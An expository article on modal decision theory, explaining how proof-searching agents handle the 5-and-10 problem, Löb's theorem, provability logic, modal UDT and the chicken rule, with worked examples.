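# Modal decision theory: how agents that search for proofs rank good and bad outcomes

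## Agents that act on proofs

Modal decision theory studies idealised computer programs, called agents, that choose their actions by searching for mathematical proofs. An agent has a short list of possible actions and a short list of possible outcomes. It searches for a proof that one of the actions leads to one of the outcomes, and it acts on what it finds. The word "modal" refers to modal logic, originally the logic of necessity and possibility. One modal logic describes exactly what a formal system of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs, and one can use it to calculate, often in half a page, what such an agent will do.

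These models are far from any practical machine, but they make precise what it means to compare actions when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Ordinary decision theory leaves this vague. The models also behave in ways that few people would guess. For example, an agent may be able to prove that one action ends in catastrophe but prove nothing as definite about the alternative. Whether it then takes the alternative depends on design details that look harmless, such as the order in which it tries the outcomes and the exact wording of the sentence it tries to prove.

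### A program inside another program

In textbook decision theory, the outcome is a function of the action, so an agent can evaluate that function for each action and choose the action with the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of its own environment has no such function available, because its choice is just one more fact about that environment. Proof-based models reduce this situation to two deterministic programs. The universe is a program U that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. Somewhere in its code, U calls the agent, a program A that returns an action. A has access to the source code of U and also to its own, since a standard technique called quining allows a program to contain a complete description of itself.

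U can be as simple as "return 10 if A returns a₁, and 5 otherwise". It can also call the agent more than once. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars into a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) writes this problem as a universe of a few lines that calls A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay out.

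A cannot simply run U to see what happens, because U runs A, which would run U again, and so on without end. Even without this loop, the run would yield only the utility of the action that A in fact takes, and no information about the other actions. A therefore has to reason about the text of U and prove sentences such as "if A returns a₁, then U returns 10". U, by contrast, can run A directly. Benja Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2014) emphasizes this asymmetry, which reappears below as a condition on formulas. Soares and Fallenstein note in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that this method is also convenient because nobody has to mark the places where U contains the agent. A proof about U's result must already account for them.

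Most of the trouble in this subject comes from the word "if". A is deterministic, so it will return exactly one action, and it is logically impossible for it to return any other. We can still assign truth values to statements about the other actions by reading "if" as the material conditional. X→Y is false when X is true and Y is false, and true in every other case. If X says that A takes an action it does not in fact take, X is false, so "if A takes this action, utility is a million" and "if A takes this action, utility is zero" are both true. Slepnev's example is that a different choice would have caused Santa to appear.

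### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

The agent needs a formal system in which to prove things, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. PA is only about numbers, but one can code programs and proofs as numbers, so that "program A returns a₁" and "there is a proof of X in PA" become sentences of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate the second of these to □X. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and ⊤ for a trivial truth. Thus □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and its negation ¬□⊥, also written Con(PA), means that PA is consistent.

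PA is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, but not the reverse. For example, adding the axiom □⊥ to PA gives a consistent system with a false axiom. Everything below assumes that PA is sound, as nearly all mathematicians believe.

Many of the models also give the agent a provability oracle, which removes the question of how long the agent should search for proofs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) defines the oracle as a device that takes a sentence from the agent and returns "yes" if PA proves it and "no" otherwise. No computer can do this for all sentences. Soares and Fallenstein think the assumption is forgivable because the aim is to define what choosing the best action means, not to supply a practical algorithm.

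One might expect PA to prove □X→X for every X, meaning "if PA proves X, then X". This is after all just what soundness amounts to. Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, rules it out almost completely: if PA proves □X→X, then PA already proves X. PA also proves the formal version of the theorem,

□(□X→X) → □X.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* gives the full proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □X→X. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B→X). If B is provable, then so is □B→X. □B is also provable, because PA can check any proof that exists, so X is provable. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □B→□X. Combined with the initial assumption, this gives □B→X, which is equivalent to B. So PA proves B, hence □B, hence X.

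When X is ⊥, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved □⊥→⊥, which is equivalent to Con(PA), it would also prove ⊥. Since PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Löb's theorem can lead a sensible-looking agent to a plainly bad choice. In the standard example, the agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and U returns the value of the bill it takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent looks for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A takes 5 then U is x, and if A takes 10 then U is y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Since the 5 is worth less, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10.

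Let P be the sentence "if A takes 5 then U is 5, and if A takes 10 then U is 0", and suppose that PA proves P. Then the agent finds a proof of the required form, with x = 5 and y = 0, and takes the 5. U returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10 and so its premise is false. Thus, if PA proves P, then P is true. This argument uses only the source code of the two programs and can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P→P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P without the initial assumption, so the agent finds a proof if it searches for long enough, and it takes the 5.

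P is true and its proof is valid, so there is no logical error. The agent proves "10 implies utility 0" and therefore takes the 5, which makes the premise false and the implication true. A valid proof of "if I take a, utility is u" is called a spurious proof when the implication holds only because the agent does not take a. Thinking longer would not help, since the proof would still be there. Swapping 5 and 10 in the code would not help much either. The same argument would make the agent take the 10 because of an equally spurious proof about the 5, so its choice would be right only by luck.

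Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, observes that if the agent takes an action, its proof system proves that it does, and so disproves every other action. This holds for any ordinary program that halts, because PA can trace the computation step by step. For each action not taken, PA therefore proves that taking it would yield utility *u*, for every value of *u*. Spurious proofs thus always exist for such agents, and the agent's choice can depend on whether it finds one before it acts. Slepnev has constructed an agent that does, with a sound proof system. The tracing argument does not carry over to agents that consult an oracle, since PA cannot in general trace such programs, but spurious proofs can still arise through Löb's theorem. Benson-Tilsen derives the bad choice for an oracle agent that looks for a utility for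 each action separately and then takes the action with the highest. Two steps of that derivation go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds this proof", and they need the further premise that PA can establish the order in which the agent looks.

### Provability logic and fixed points

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, and it would be tiresome to invent a new one for every design. Provability logic makes them mechanical. Its formulas consist of variables, ⊥, the usual connectives and the box. The standard system is GL, after Gödel and Löb. It has all propositional tautologies as axioms, together with

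□(X→Y) → (□X→□Y) and □(□X→X) → □X,

and two rules: from X and X→Y infer Y, and from X infer □X. There is no axiom □X→X, for the reason just given.

Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL describes provability in PA exactly. GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences. He also showed that a system called GLS proves a formula if and only if every sentence obtained this way is true. GLS is formed by adding every instance of □X→X to the theorems of GL and keeping only the first rule. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) states both results. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report a computer-checked proof of the first theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, and they know of no earlier one.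 GL is also decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether GL proves any given formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases are hard, but the formulas in this field are mostly short.

To get from a program to a formula one reads the source code. Fallenstein's tutorial has the following agent for the universe that returns 10 if A returns a₁ and 5 otherwise. Ask the oracle about "if A returns a₁, U returns 10", and if the answer is yes, return a₁. Otherwise ask about a₂ in the same way, and return a₂ whatever the answer. Now reuse the letters and write A for the sentence "the agent returns a₁" and U for "the universe returns 10". Then PA proves

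A ↔ □(A→U) and U ↔ A.

The first formula describes the agent, and the second describes its universe. A appears on both sides of the first formula, so we have to solve it for A.

Some equations of this sort, such as p ↔ ¬p, have no solution, and others, such as p ↔ p, have solutions that are not equivalent. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem in 1975. It shows that if the variable on the right appears only inside boxes, an algorithm can find a solution that does not contain the variable, and GL proves any two solutions equivalent. For instance, the equation p ↔ ¬□p describes Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. The solution is ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is also equivalent to the consistency of PA.

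The theorem extends to several equations at once, as Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* (2014) explains. A formula is fully modalized if all its variables are inside boxes. Formulas for agents must be fully modalized, but formulas for universes can have variables outside boxes, as U ↔ A does. This reflects the asymmetry described earlier, in which the universe can run the agent but the agent can rely only on proofs about the universe. According to the primer, the solution is unique even among non-modal sentences of arithmetic, so the sentence "the agent returns a₁", with all the agent's source code inside it, is provably equivalent to the calculated formula.

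### Calculating by worlds

There is a way to find these solutions that needs no knowledge of the general algorithm. Picture a row of worlds with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world every formula is either true or false. The connectives work as usual within a world, and ⊥ is false everywhere. The box has one rule:

□X holds at a world if X holds at all lower-numbered worlds.

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed formula holds there, including □⊥. At every higher world, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails at world 0. The formula □□⊥ holds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 on. One can think of world 0 as a situation in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, and of world 1 as one in which PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

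To read off results about arithmetic from the row, one needs two facts about closed formulas, that is, formulas without variables.

- PA proves a closed formula if and only if it holds at every world.
- A closed formula is true in arithmetic if and only if it holds at all sufficiently high worlds.

Con(PA), for example, fails at world 0 and holds at every other world. So it is true, and PA does not prove it.

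The first fact is in Icard and Joosten's *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020). GL in general needs worlds that branch like a tree, but the truth of a closed formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest path down from it, so a single line of worlds is enough for closed formulas. The second fact follows from a normal form that *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) recalls, in which every closed formula of GL is equivalent to a Boolean combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. Each of these building blocks is false from some world onwards, and each is false in arithmetic, given that PA is sound. High enough up, the worlds therefore agree with arithmetic about every building block of a given formula, and so about the formula itself.

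The worlds also help explain the fixed-point theorem. If A occurs only inside boxes on the right of its equation, its value at any world depends only on lower worlds, so working upwards from world 0 gives it exactly one value at each world. This process can soon stop, because a boxed formula that fails at one world fails at all higher ones and so changes its value at most once. Once two neighbouring worlds agree on every boxed formula in the problem, including any in the definition of the universe, all higher worlds are the same.

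Löb's theorem then follows by induction on the worlds. Suppose □X→X holds at every world. At world 0, □X holds automatically, so X holds. Then □X holds at world 1, so X holds there too, and so on for every higher world.

Let F be "the 5-and-10 agent takes the 5", so that ¬F means that it takes the 10. The agent takes the 5 if PA proves one of three sentences, with (x, y) equal to (5, 0), (10, 0) or (10, 5). The first sentence is equivalent to F, because its first half is always true and its second half, "if the agent takes 10 then U is 0", can hold only if the agent does not take 10. The other two are contradictory, since their first halves require ¬F and their second halves require F. If PA proved either of them, it would also prove F, so the agent's definition reduces to F ↔ □F. At world 0 the box holds, so F is true. At world 1 F has held at every earlier world, so F is true again. The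 same reasoning applies to every later world, so F holds at all of them and PA proves that the agent takes the 5.

This equation makes the statement that the agent chooses the 5 a Henkin sentence, one that asserts its own provability. The logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether such a sentence is provable, and Löb found his theorem while answering him.

Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) studies the formula A ↔ □(A→U) for four choices of U. A stands for an agent that can act or refrain, and U for the outcome it wants.

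If U is true at every world, then so are A→U, □(A→U) and therefore A. The agent acts, though U would hold even if it didn't. If U is the same as A, then A→U is the tautology A→A, so A again holds at every world. This is the short program from Fallenstein's tutorial, and it gets 10.

If U is false, A→U is equivalent to ¬A, and the equation becomes A ↔ □¬A. At world 0 the box is true, so A is true. At world 1 the box requires ¬A at world 0, which fails, so A is false. A is false at every later world for the same reason. Since A is true only at world 0, it is equivalent to □⊥, which is false in arithmetic. In the last case, U is ¬A, so the agent gets what it wants by refraining. A→¬A is also equivalent to ¬A, so the equation and its solution are the same, but now U is true because A is false.

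| U | A at world 0 | A at world 1 and above | A is equivalent to | In arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | ⊤ | A true, U true |
| false | true | false | □⊥ | A false, U false |
| equal to A | true | true | ⊤ | A true, U true |
| equal to not-A | true | false | □⊥ | A false, U true |

U is true in every case where it can be. Slepnev interprets this as a kind of causality between mathematical sentences. A has no physical influence on U, but the relation between their definitions gives U the truth value that A is designed to bring about.

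In the column for world 0, A is true in all four rows, even where acting defeats the agent's purpose, because every statement has a proof there, including the statement that acting is a good idea. World 0 is not the actual world, but PA cannot rule it out, so whatever PA proves must also hold there. An agent's behaviour at world 0 can therefore determine what the agent can prove, and so what it does in reality.

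### Where the models came from

This work began on the discussion site LessWrong. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Slepnev, a programmer, described an agent that looks for proofs of "agent()==A implies world()==U" up to some maximum length, then takes the action with the largest U. He presented it as a formal version of ideas of Vladimir Nesov, who had built on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. The length limit was an arbitrary constant, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* removed it in December 2011. That version combined the oracle with Nesov's chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Meanwhile, Patrick LaVictoire and others had used GL to analyse programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. In November 2014 Slepnev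 recast the oracle agent in the same logic, and Fallenstein, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote the tutorial and the primer that turned the idea into a general framework. The resulting agent, modal UDT, tries the outcomes from best to worst.

### A small problem with a catastrophe in it

The later designs are easiest to compare on a single example. The following one is a constructed exercise and does not come from the literature. An agent must take exactly one of two actions, S and C. Action S yields utility 10 if PA is consistent and 8 otherwise. Action C yields −100. In symbols:

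- U = 10 ↔ S ∧ ¬□⊥
- U = 8 ↔ S ∧ □⊥
- U = −100 ↔ C

In terms of worlds, S is worth 8 at world 0 and 10 at every higher world, while C is worth −100 everywhere. PA is consistent, so S actually yields 10. The consistency of PA represents any true fact that the agent cannot prove. The gap between 8 and 10 is deliberately small, so that nobody would need to know which of the two S yields in order to choose between S and C.

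From the definition of U alone, however, the agent can immediately prove the exact utility of C, which is −100, but not that of S. It can immediately prove that the utility of S is 8 or 10, and so at least 8, but proving which one would require PA to prove or refute its own consistency. Other proofs may exist, because the agent's own code is also part of the problem and, as with the two banknotes, what the agent does can make an implication provable.

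## Searching from the best outcome downwards

The agent that took the 5 was looking for any provable pair of utilities that ranked the 5 above the 10. Modal UDT instead goes through the outcomes from best to worst. It looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, and turns to the second-best only if there is no such action. On the same problem this agent takes the 10, and a short argument shows that spurious proofs can never leave it with a worse outcome than one PA proves it can reach.

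### The algorithm and its formula

Number the outcomes from 1, the best, to n, the worst, and the actions from 1 to m. Write Uⱼ for "outcome j occurs" and Aᵢ for "the agent takes action i". Modal UDT consists of two nested loops and a fallback:

- For each outcome j = 1, …, n:
  - For each action i = 1, …, m:
    - If PA proves Aᵢ→Uⱼ, take action i and stop.
- If the loops end without a proof, take action 1.

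If two actions provably lead to the same outcome, the inner loop picks the one with the lower number. The last line gives the default action, about which the agent has proved nothing. The default is action 1 only by convention.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the search with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Because the agents are identical, they always do the same thing, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating leads to 3 or a proof that defecting does. It finds neither, moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

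To calculate with the algorithm we need a formula for each action. Arrange the pairs (j, i) in the order in which the loops reach them, so that (h, k) comes before (j, i) if h is a better outcome than j, or if h = j and k is less than i. Fallenstein's formula for any action i other than action 1 is then

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ ( □(Aᵢ→Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aₖ→Uₕ) ),

where the large ∨ ("or") runs over all outcomes j, and the large ∧ ("and") over all pairs (h, k) that come before (j, i). The part □(Aᵢ→Uⱼ) means that PA proves that action i leads to outcome j. The negated boxes mean that the search has not already stopped: no action provably leads to a better outcome than j, and no action with a lower number than i provably leads to j itself. The large ∨ is there because any of the n outcomes can be the reason for taking action i. Action 1 has the same formula with one more alternative, in which ¬□(Aₖ→Uₕ) holds for every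 pair. This is the default case.

With two actions and two outcomes, for example, the formula for action 2 is

A₂ ↔ [□(A₂→U₁) ∧ ¬□(A₁→U₁)] ∨ [□(A₂→U₂) ∧ ¬□(A₁→U₁) ∧ ¬□(A₂→U₁) ∧ ¬□(A₁→U₂)].

Either some pair is the first provable one or no pair is provable, so exactly one of the formulas A₁, …, Aₘ is true, and PA can prove this. All the variables on the right are inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem applies and the agent has a definite behaviour in every universe that a modal formula can describe. In every such universe, all boxes hold at world 0, so the search stops at its first pair there and the agent takes action 1, however bad that action is.

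### Collecting all the proofs

In Slepnev's own version, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, this outcome occurs" instead of looping over outcomes. It then picks the best outcome among them and takes the first action paired with it. If the collection is empty, it takes an arbitrary action.

This agent makes the same choice as the nested loops. If at least one pair is provable, the loops stop at the first one they reach. Since they check pairs in order of outcome, best first, and then by action number, this pair has the best outcome of any provable pair and the lowest action number among those with that outcome. The collecting agent picks the same pair. If no pair is provable, both agents take the default, which we can set to the same action. The two descriptions therefore give the same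 action for every combination of true and false boxes, so their formulas are logically equivalent, and by the uniqueness of fixed points so are the resulting choices. The loops are shorter to write down, because a literal translation of the collecting version would need a case for every possible set of provable pairs, and two actions with three outcomes already give 64 sets.

Slepnev lets the agent set the truth values of several sentences at once, so that one "action" is a whole assignment of values. For a single sentence a and a single desired outcome o, he works the formula out as

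□(a→o) ∨ (□(a→¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a→o)).

The agent acts if acting provably brings about o. It also acts if acting provably fails to bring about o and there is no proof that refraining would do better. The first condition alone gives the simpler agent A ↔ □(A→U) from the previous section, which has no rule for comparing bad outcomes.

### Why the agent can trust the proof it acts on

Suppose the search stops at outcome j and action i. The agent takes action i, so Aᵢ is true. PA proves Aᵢ→Uⱼ, and PA is sound, so this implication is true too. Uⱼ is therefore true, and the agent gets outcome j. The agent never acts on a spurious proof, because acting on it would make Aᵢ true.

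Suppose that PA proves that some action k leads to outcome h. The search stops at h at the latest, so the agent gets h or something better. PA may also spuriously prove that k leads to the worst outcome, but this makes no difference because the search stops before reaching that outcome. If PA spuriously proves that some action leads to an outcome better than h, the search stops earlier, and by the previous argument the agent actually gets an outcome better than h. The agent always gets the best outcome that any action provably leads to, provided there is at least one such proof.

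Other ways of searching lack this protection. Demski and Garrabrant mention an agent that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to and then takes the action that looks better. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first, and an early spurious proof that the 10 is worthless will make it take the 5.

One of Slepnev's examples applies the argument to four possible choices. The agent controls two sentences, a₁ and a₂, and wants a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ to be true. Making a₁ true and a₂ false provably achieves this. The agent would choose another combination only if PA proved that that combination also achieves the goal. But the goal would then fail, so PA would have proved something false. Slepnev notes that this reasoning takes place outside PA, which cannot prove its own soundness.

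The same reasoning fills a small gap in the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither action yields 3, but this alone does not rule out a spurious proof that one of them does. If PA proved that cooperating leads to 3, the agent would cooperate and, because PA is sound, get 3, which is impossible. So there is no such proof, and by the same argument there is none for defecting.

Soares and Fallenstein derive the agent's success from the consistency of PA, but consistency is not quite enough. Suppose an agent searches for proofs in PA with the false axiom □⊥ added. This system is consistent but unsound. The agent's possible actions are, in order, taking a 10 and taking a 5, and its list of utilities is 20, 10, 5, although neither action yields 20. Only world 0 satisfies the new axiom, so the system proves whatever holds at world 0. There the agent takes its first action, the 10. The system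 therefore proves that the agent does not take the 5, and hence that taking the 5 would yield 20, but it does not prove the same of the 10. So the agent takes the 5, expecting 20, and gets 5.

The argument also requires the agent running the search to be the agent whose actions the proofs are about. Soares and Fallenstein write the algorithm so that it can also take another agent's source code and recommend what that agent should do. In their example, the other agent can return High, Med or Low, for outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, but its program always returns Low. PA proves that it does not return Med, and hence that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The recommendation does not change what the other program does, so the premise that it returns Med stays false and the mistake goes undetected.

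### The 5-and-10 problem again

Give modal UDT the two banknotes and the utilities 10, 5 and 0. Let taking the 5 be action 1, which looks like the less favourable order. The search begins with the sentence "if I take the 5, utility is 10". Taking the 5 yields 5, so this sentence can be true only if the agent does not take the 5. The next sentence is "if I take the 10, utility is 10". PA proves it from the code of the universe alone, so the search goes no further. The agent thus takes the 5 only if PA proves that it does not. With F for "the agent takes the 5", this gives

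F ↔ □¬F.

At world 0 the box holds and the agent takes the 5. At world 1 and every higher world the box fails, because F is true at world 0, and the agent takes the 10. So F is equivalent to □⊥, which is false, and the agent actually takes the 10. The equation for the earlier, unsuccessful agent was F ↔ □F, which differs from this one by a single negation.

PA does not prove "if I take the 10, utility is 0", the spurious sentence that misled the earlier agent, because it is false at world 1, where modal UDT takes the 10 and gets 10. For each of the two actions, PA proves only one utility, and it is the correct one.

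If taking the 10 is action 1, the calculation is shorter. The first sentence is now "if I take the 10, utility is 10". PA proves it, and the agent takes the 10 at every world. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the 5, and so proves both "if I take the 5, utility is 10" and "if I take the 5, utility is 0". These proofs are spurious, but they do no harm because the agent has already got the best outcome.

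Slepnev had overlooked this case. His post originally said that the design made spurious implications unprovable, and left the proof to the reader as an easy exercise. Fallenstein objected in a comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, using this same example with 10 and 5 as the only outcomes, and suggested the weaker claim that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious implications. Slepnev agreed, and the post now claims that spurious implications can never lead to a suboptimal outcome.

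To prove Fallenstein's version, suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. Then PA also proves that if the agent takes a, it gets outcome 1, since a false premise implies anything. The search therefore stops at outcome 1, and the agent gets that outcome. It does so by taking some other action, because taking a would make what PA proved about a false. So if the agent gets anything less than the best outcome on its list, PA does not prove, for any action, that the agent doesn't take it.

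This rules out every implication that PA could derive from a refuted premise. To exclude all spurious implications, we also need to assume that PA can prove the genuine outcome of each action, an assumption Slepnev builds into his notion of a fair problem. If PA also proved that the same action led to a different outcome, the two results together would imply that the agent does not take the action. PA would then refute the action, which is the case already ruled out.

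### The chicken rule

Before modal UDT, the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* needed an explicit instruction to keep spurious proofs away. Its algorithm has three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a some utility u such that PA proves "if I take a, utility is u". If there is no such proof for one of the actions, give up.
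3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe": if PA proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes it. In a comment under the post, Nesov dates the rule's explicit form to April 2011 and gives his original wording: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." If PA is sound, the agent never carries out step 1, because doing so would make a statement that PA had proved false. The rule therefore ensures that PA cannot prove that the agent avoids any particular action.

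Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves that taking the closed box alone yields 1,000,000 and that taking both boxes yields 1,000. This follows from the code of the universe, without examining the agent.

**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved that taking the closed box alone yields 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would imply that the agent does not take the closed box alone. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false and would be unsound.

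The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes only the closed box. Slepnev first wrote that the agent would make the formal system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the difference. Because the agent consults an oracle, PA cannot prove what the agent does just by following its computation step by step. The agent might take an action without PA proving that it does, and then PA would have a false theorem but no contradiction.

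Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the chicken rule because an agent that follows it seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious analogue is to immediately take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability of such actions to something infinitesimal. Demski nevertheless sees a use for the rule in agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that computes expected utility conditional on each action would have to divide by zero for any action it is certain not to take, and the chicken rule prevents this certainty.

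### How descending search contains the rule

Modal UDT has no step 1, the chicken rule. When Slepnev recast the oracle agent in modal logic, he noticed that the rule was gone and said in the comments that he could not remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent needed the rule because it looks for only one utility per action. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, it would also prove that the action leads to every utility, and the agent might find a low one and stop looking. The chicken rule prevents this. An agent that considers all the provable utilities of an action and goes by the highest does not have this problem. As Demski explained in the same discussion, a proof that the agent will not take an action also lets it prove arbitrarily good outcomes for that action, which gives the agent a reason to take it.

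In modal UDT, a refuted action automatically counts as provably leading to the best outcome. The agent takes it unless another action with a lower number also provably leads to that outcome. Because the explicit rule has no such exception, the 2011 agent cannot prove what it will do, whereas modal UDT sometimes can.

The exception disappears if the list contains a utility that no action can reach. For example, we can add 20 to the top of the list used by the agent that considers the 10 before the 5. At world 0 this agent takes the 10, the first action it considers. At world 1 there is no proof that the 10 yields 20, because the agent took the 10 at world 0 and got only 10. But it did not take the 5 at world 0, so at world 1 the sentence "if I take the 5, utility is 20" counts as proved, and the agent takes the 5. From world 2 on, neither action provably yields 20, and the agent takes the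 10 because it provably yields 10. The table compares this agent with the others.

| Agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Utilities that PA proves for taking the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT, 5 first | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Modal UDT, 10 first | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10, 5 and 0 |
| Modal UDT, 10 first, with 20 added | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2011 agent, 10 first | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 on the list, modal UDT behaves exactly like the agent with the explicit rule. All four agents take the 10 in reality, but the detour at world 1 prevents PA from proving this about the last two, which eliminates the spurious proofs about the 5. A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* derives the same pattern without using worlds. If PA proves that an agent with the chicken rule doesn't take the first action it checks, then PA is inconsistent. If there are only two actions and PA proves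 that the agent doesn't take the second, then PA together with the axiom Con(PA) is inconsistent. In terms of worlds, the first case can occur only at world 0 and the second only at worlds 0 and 1.

Benson-Tilsen uses a similar device for an agent that looks for a utility for each action separately. For every action, the agent first tries the value ∞, a symbol that ranks above all real utilities. If PA refuted an action, the agent would find a proof that the action is worth ∞. It would then take some action with this value, and PA would be unsound. Since PA is sound, it refutes no action, and the agent finds only the genuine utilities. Benson-Tilsen calls this analogous to Nesov's rule and proves that, for agents of this kind, only an order that starts at the top is safe in every problem.

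The complaint about self-knowledge therefore also applies to modal UDT, except when the agent gets the best outcome on its list. It may then be able to prove what it will do. With any worse outcome, PA cannot rule out any of its actions.

### Maximising over all provable utility functions

In 2018 a contributor writing as Gurkenglas independently arrived at a similar idea. *A simple approach to 5-and-10* starts with an agent that looks for a function f from actions to utilities such that PA proves U = f(A), where A is the action taken, and then takes the action with the highest f. In the 5-and-10 problem this agent can find the function that assigns 5 to taking the 5 and 0 to taking the 10, and Löb's theorem again makes the mistake provable. Gurkenglas's remedy, based on a fellow student's suggestion, is to find all such functions and take their pointwise maximum, which gives each action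 the highest value that any of the functions assigns to it. The agent then takes the action with the highest resulting value.

The functions the agent finds include the true one, so it rates the best action at no less than its true value. For the agent to take a worse action, some provable function would have to give that action at least as high a value. But the agent would then get the utility that function assigns, so the action would not be worse. This is the argument for modal UDT in a different form.

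Gurkenglas adds that the agent can never prove what it is going to do. This is too strong, for the same reason that Slepnev's original claim was. If 10 is the highest utility that the functions may take and the agent breaks ties in favour of the 10, the pointwise maximum for the 10 is always 10 and no other action can exceed it, so PA can prove that the agent takes the 10.

Slepnev replied that Gurkenglas had reinvented the agent of 2011. Gurkenglas thought that the new version did not need the chicken rule, and Slepnev confirmed that he and others had later come to the same conclusion. He added that it is unclear when an agent should stop looking for "all" functions. With finitely many candidates, an oracle solves the problem, and modal UDT does not need an oracle in practice, because GL is decidable and a computer can work out the agent's choice. Slepnev wrote that nobody knows whether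 the 5-and-10 problem comes back if the agent instead checks all proofs up to some maximum length.

Gurkenglas's rule agrees with modal UDT as long as every action has at least one provable utility. PA proves U = f(A) exactly when it proves for each action a that taking a yields f(a). The agent therefore finds every function that assigns each action one of its provable utilities, and the pointwise maximum of these functions gives each action its highest provable utility. But if any action has no provable utility, the agent finds no function and cannot choose an action, even when another action provably leads to the best outcome. The 2011 agent gives up in the same situation. In a comment, Gurkenglas allows f to be partial, or undefined for some actions, which would avoid the problem. Modal UDT also avoids it, because it needs only one provable pair of an action and a utility to act. In the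 problem with actions S and C at the end of the previous section, the only pair that PA can prove from the definition of U alone is C with utility −100.

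## Proving an exact utility or proving "at least this much"

The exact searches described so far look for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, utility equals u". In the problem of S and C, the definition of U lets PA prove an exact value only for C. A lower-bound search looks for proofs of "if I take action a, utility is at least u". If S comes before C and everything else stays the same, the exact search takes C, while the lower-bound search takes S.

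A writer can easily choose the exact form without noticing the alternative. Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* describe the search for Newcomb's problem in English. The agent first checks whether one of its actions gets it the contents of both boxes, then whether one gets it "only box 2", then "only box 1". The word "only" makes these sentences exact. The exact form does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because PA can prove the exact result of each action.

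### What follows from each kind of proof

If PA proves that S yields at least 8, it also proves that S yields at least 7, at least 0 and at least −100. In general, a proof of one lower bound gives a proof of every smaller one, so provable lower bounds are closed downwards.

A proof that action S yields a utility of exactly 8 does not prove that S yields any lower utility, such as 7. PA can prove two different exact utilities for S only if it refutes S. So for any action, PA proves no exact utility, exactly one, or, if it refutes the action, all of them.

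A proof of an exact utility also proves a lower bound of the same size. The converse fails because a lower bound is a disjunction. If the possible utilities are 10, 8 and −100, then "utility is at least 8" means "utility is 10 or utility is 8", and PA can prove a disjunction without proving either side. The simplest example is the tautology □⊥ ∨ ¬□⊥, "PA is inconsistent or PA is consistent", because PA proves neither half. The utility of S has the same structure.

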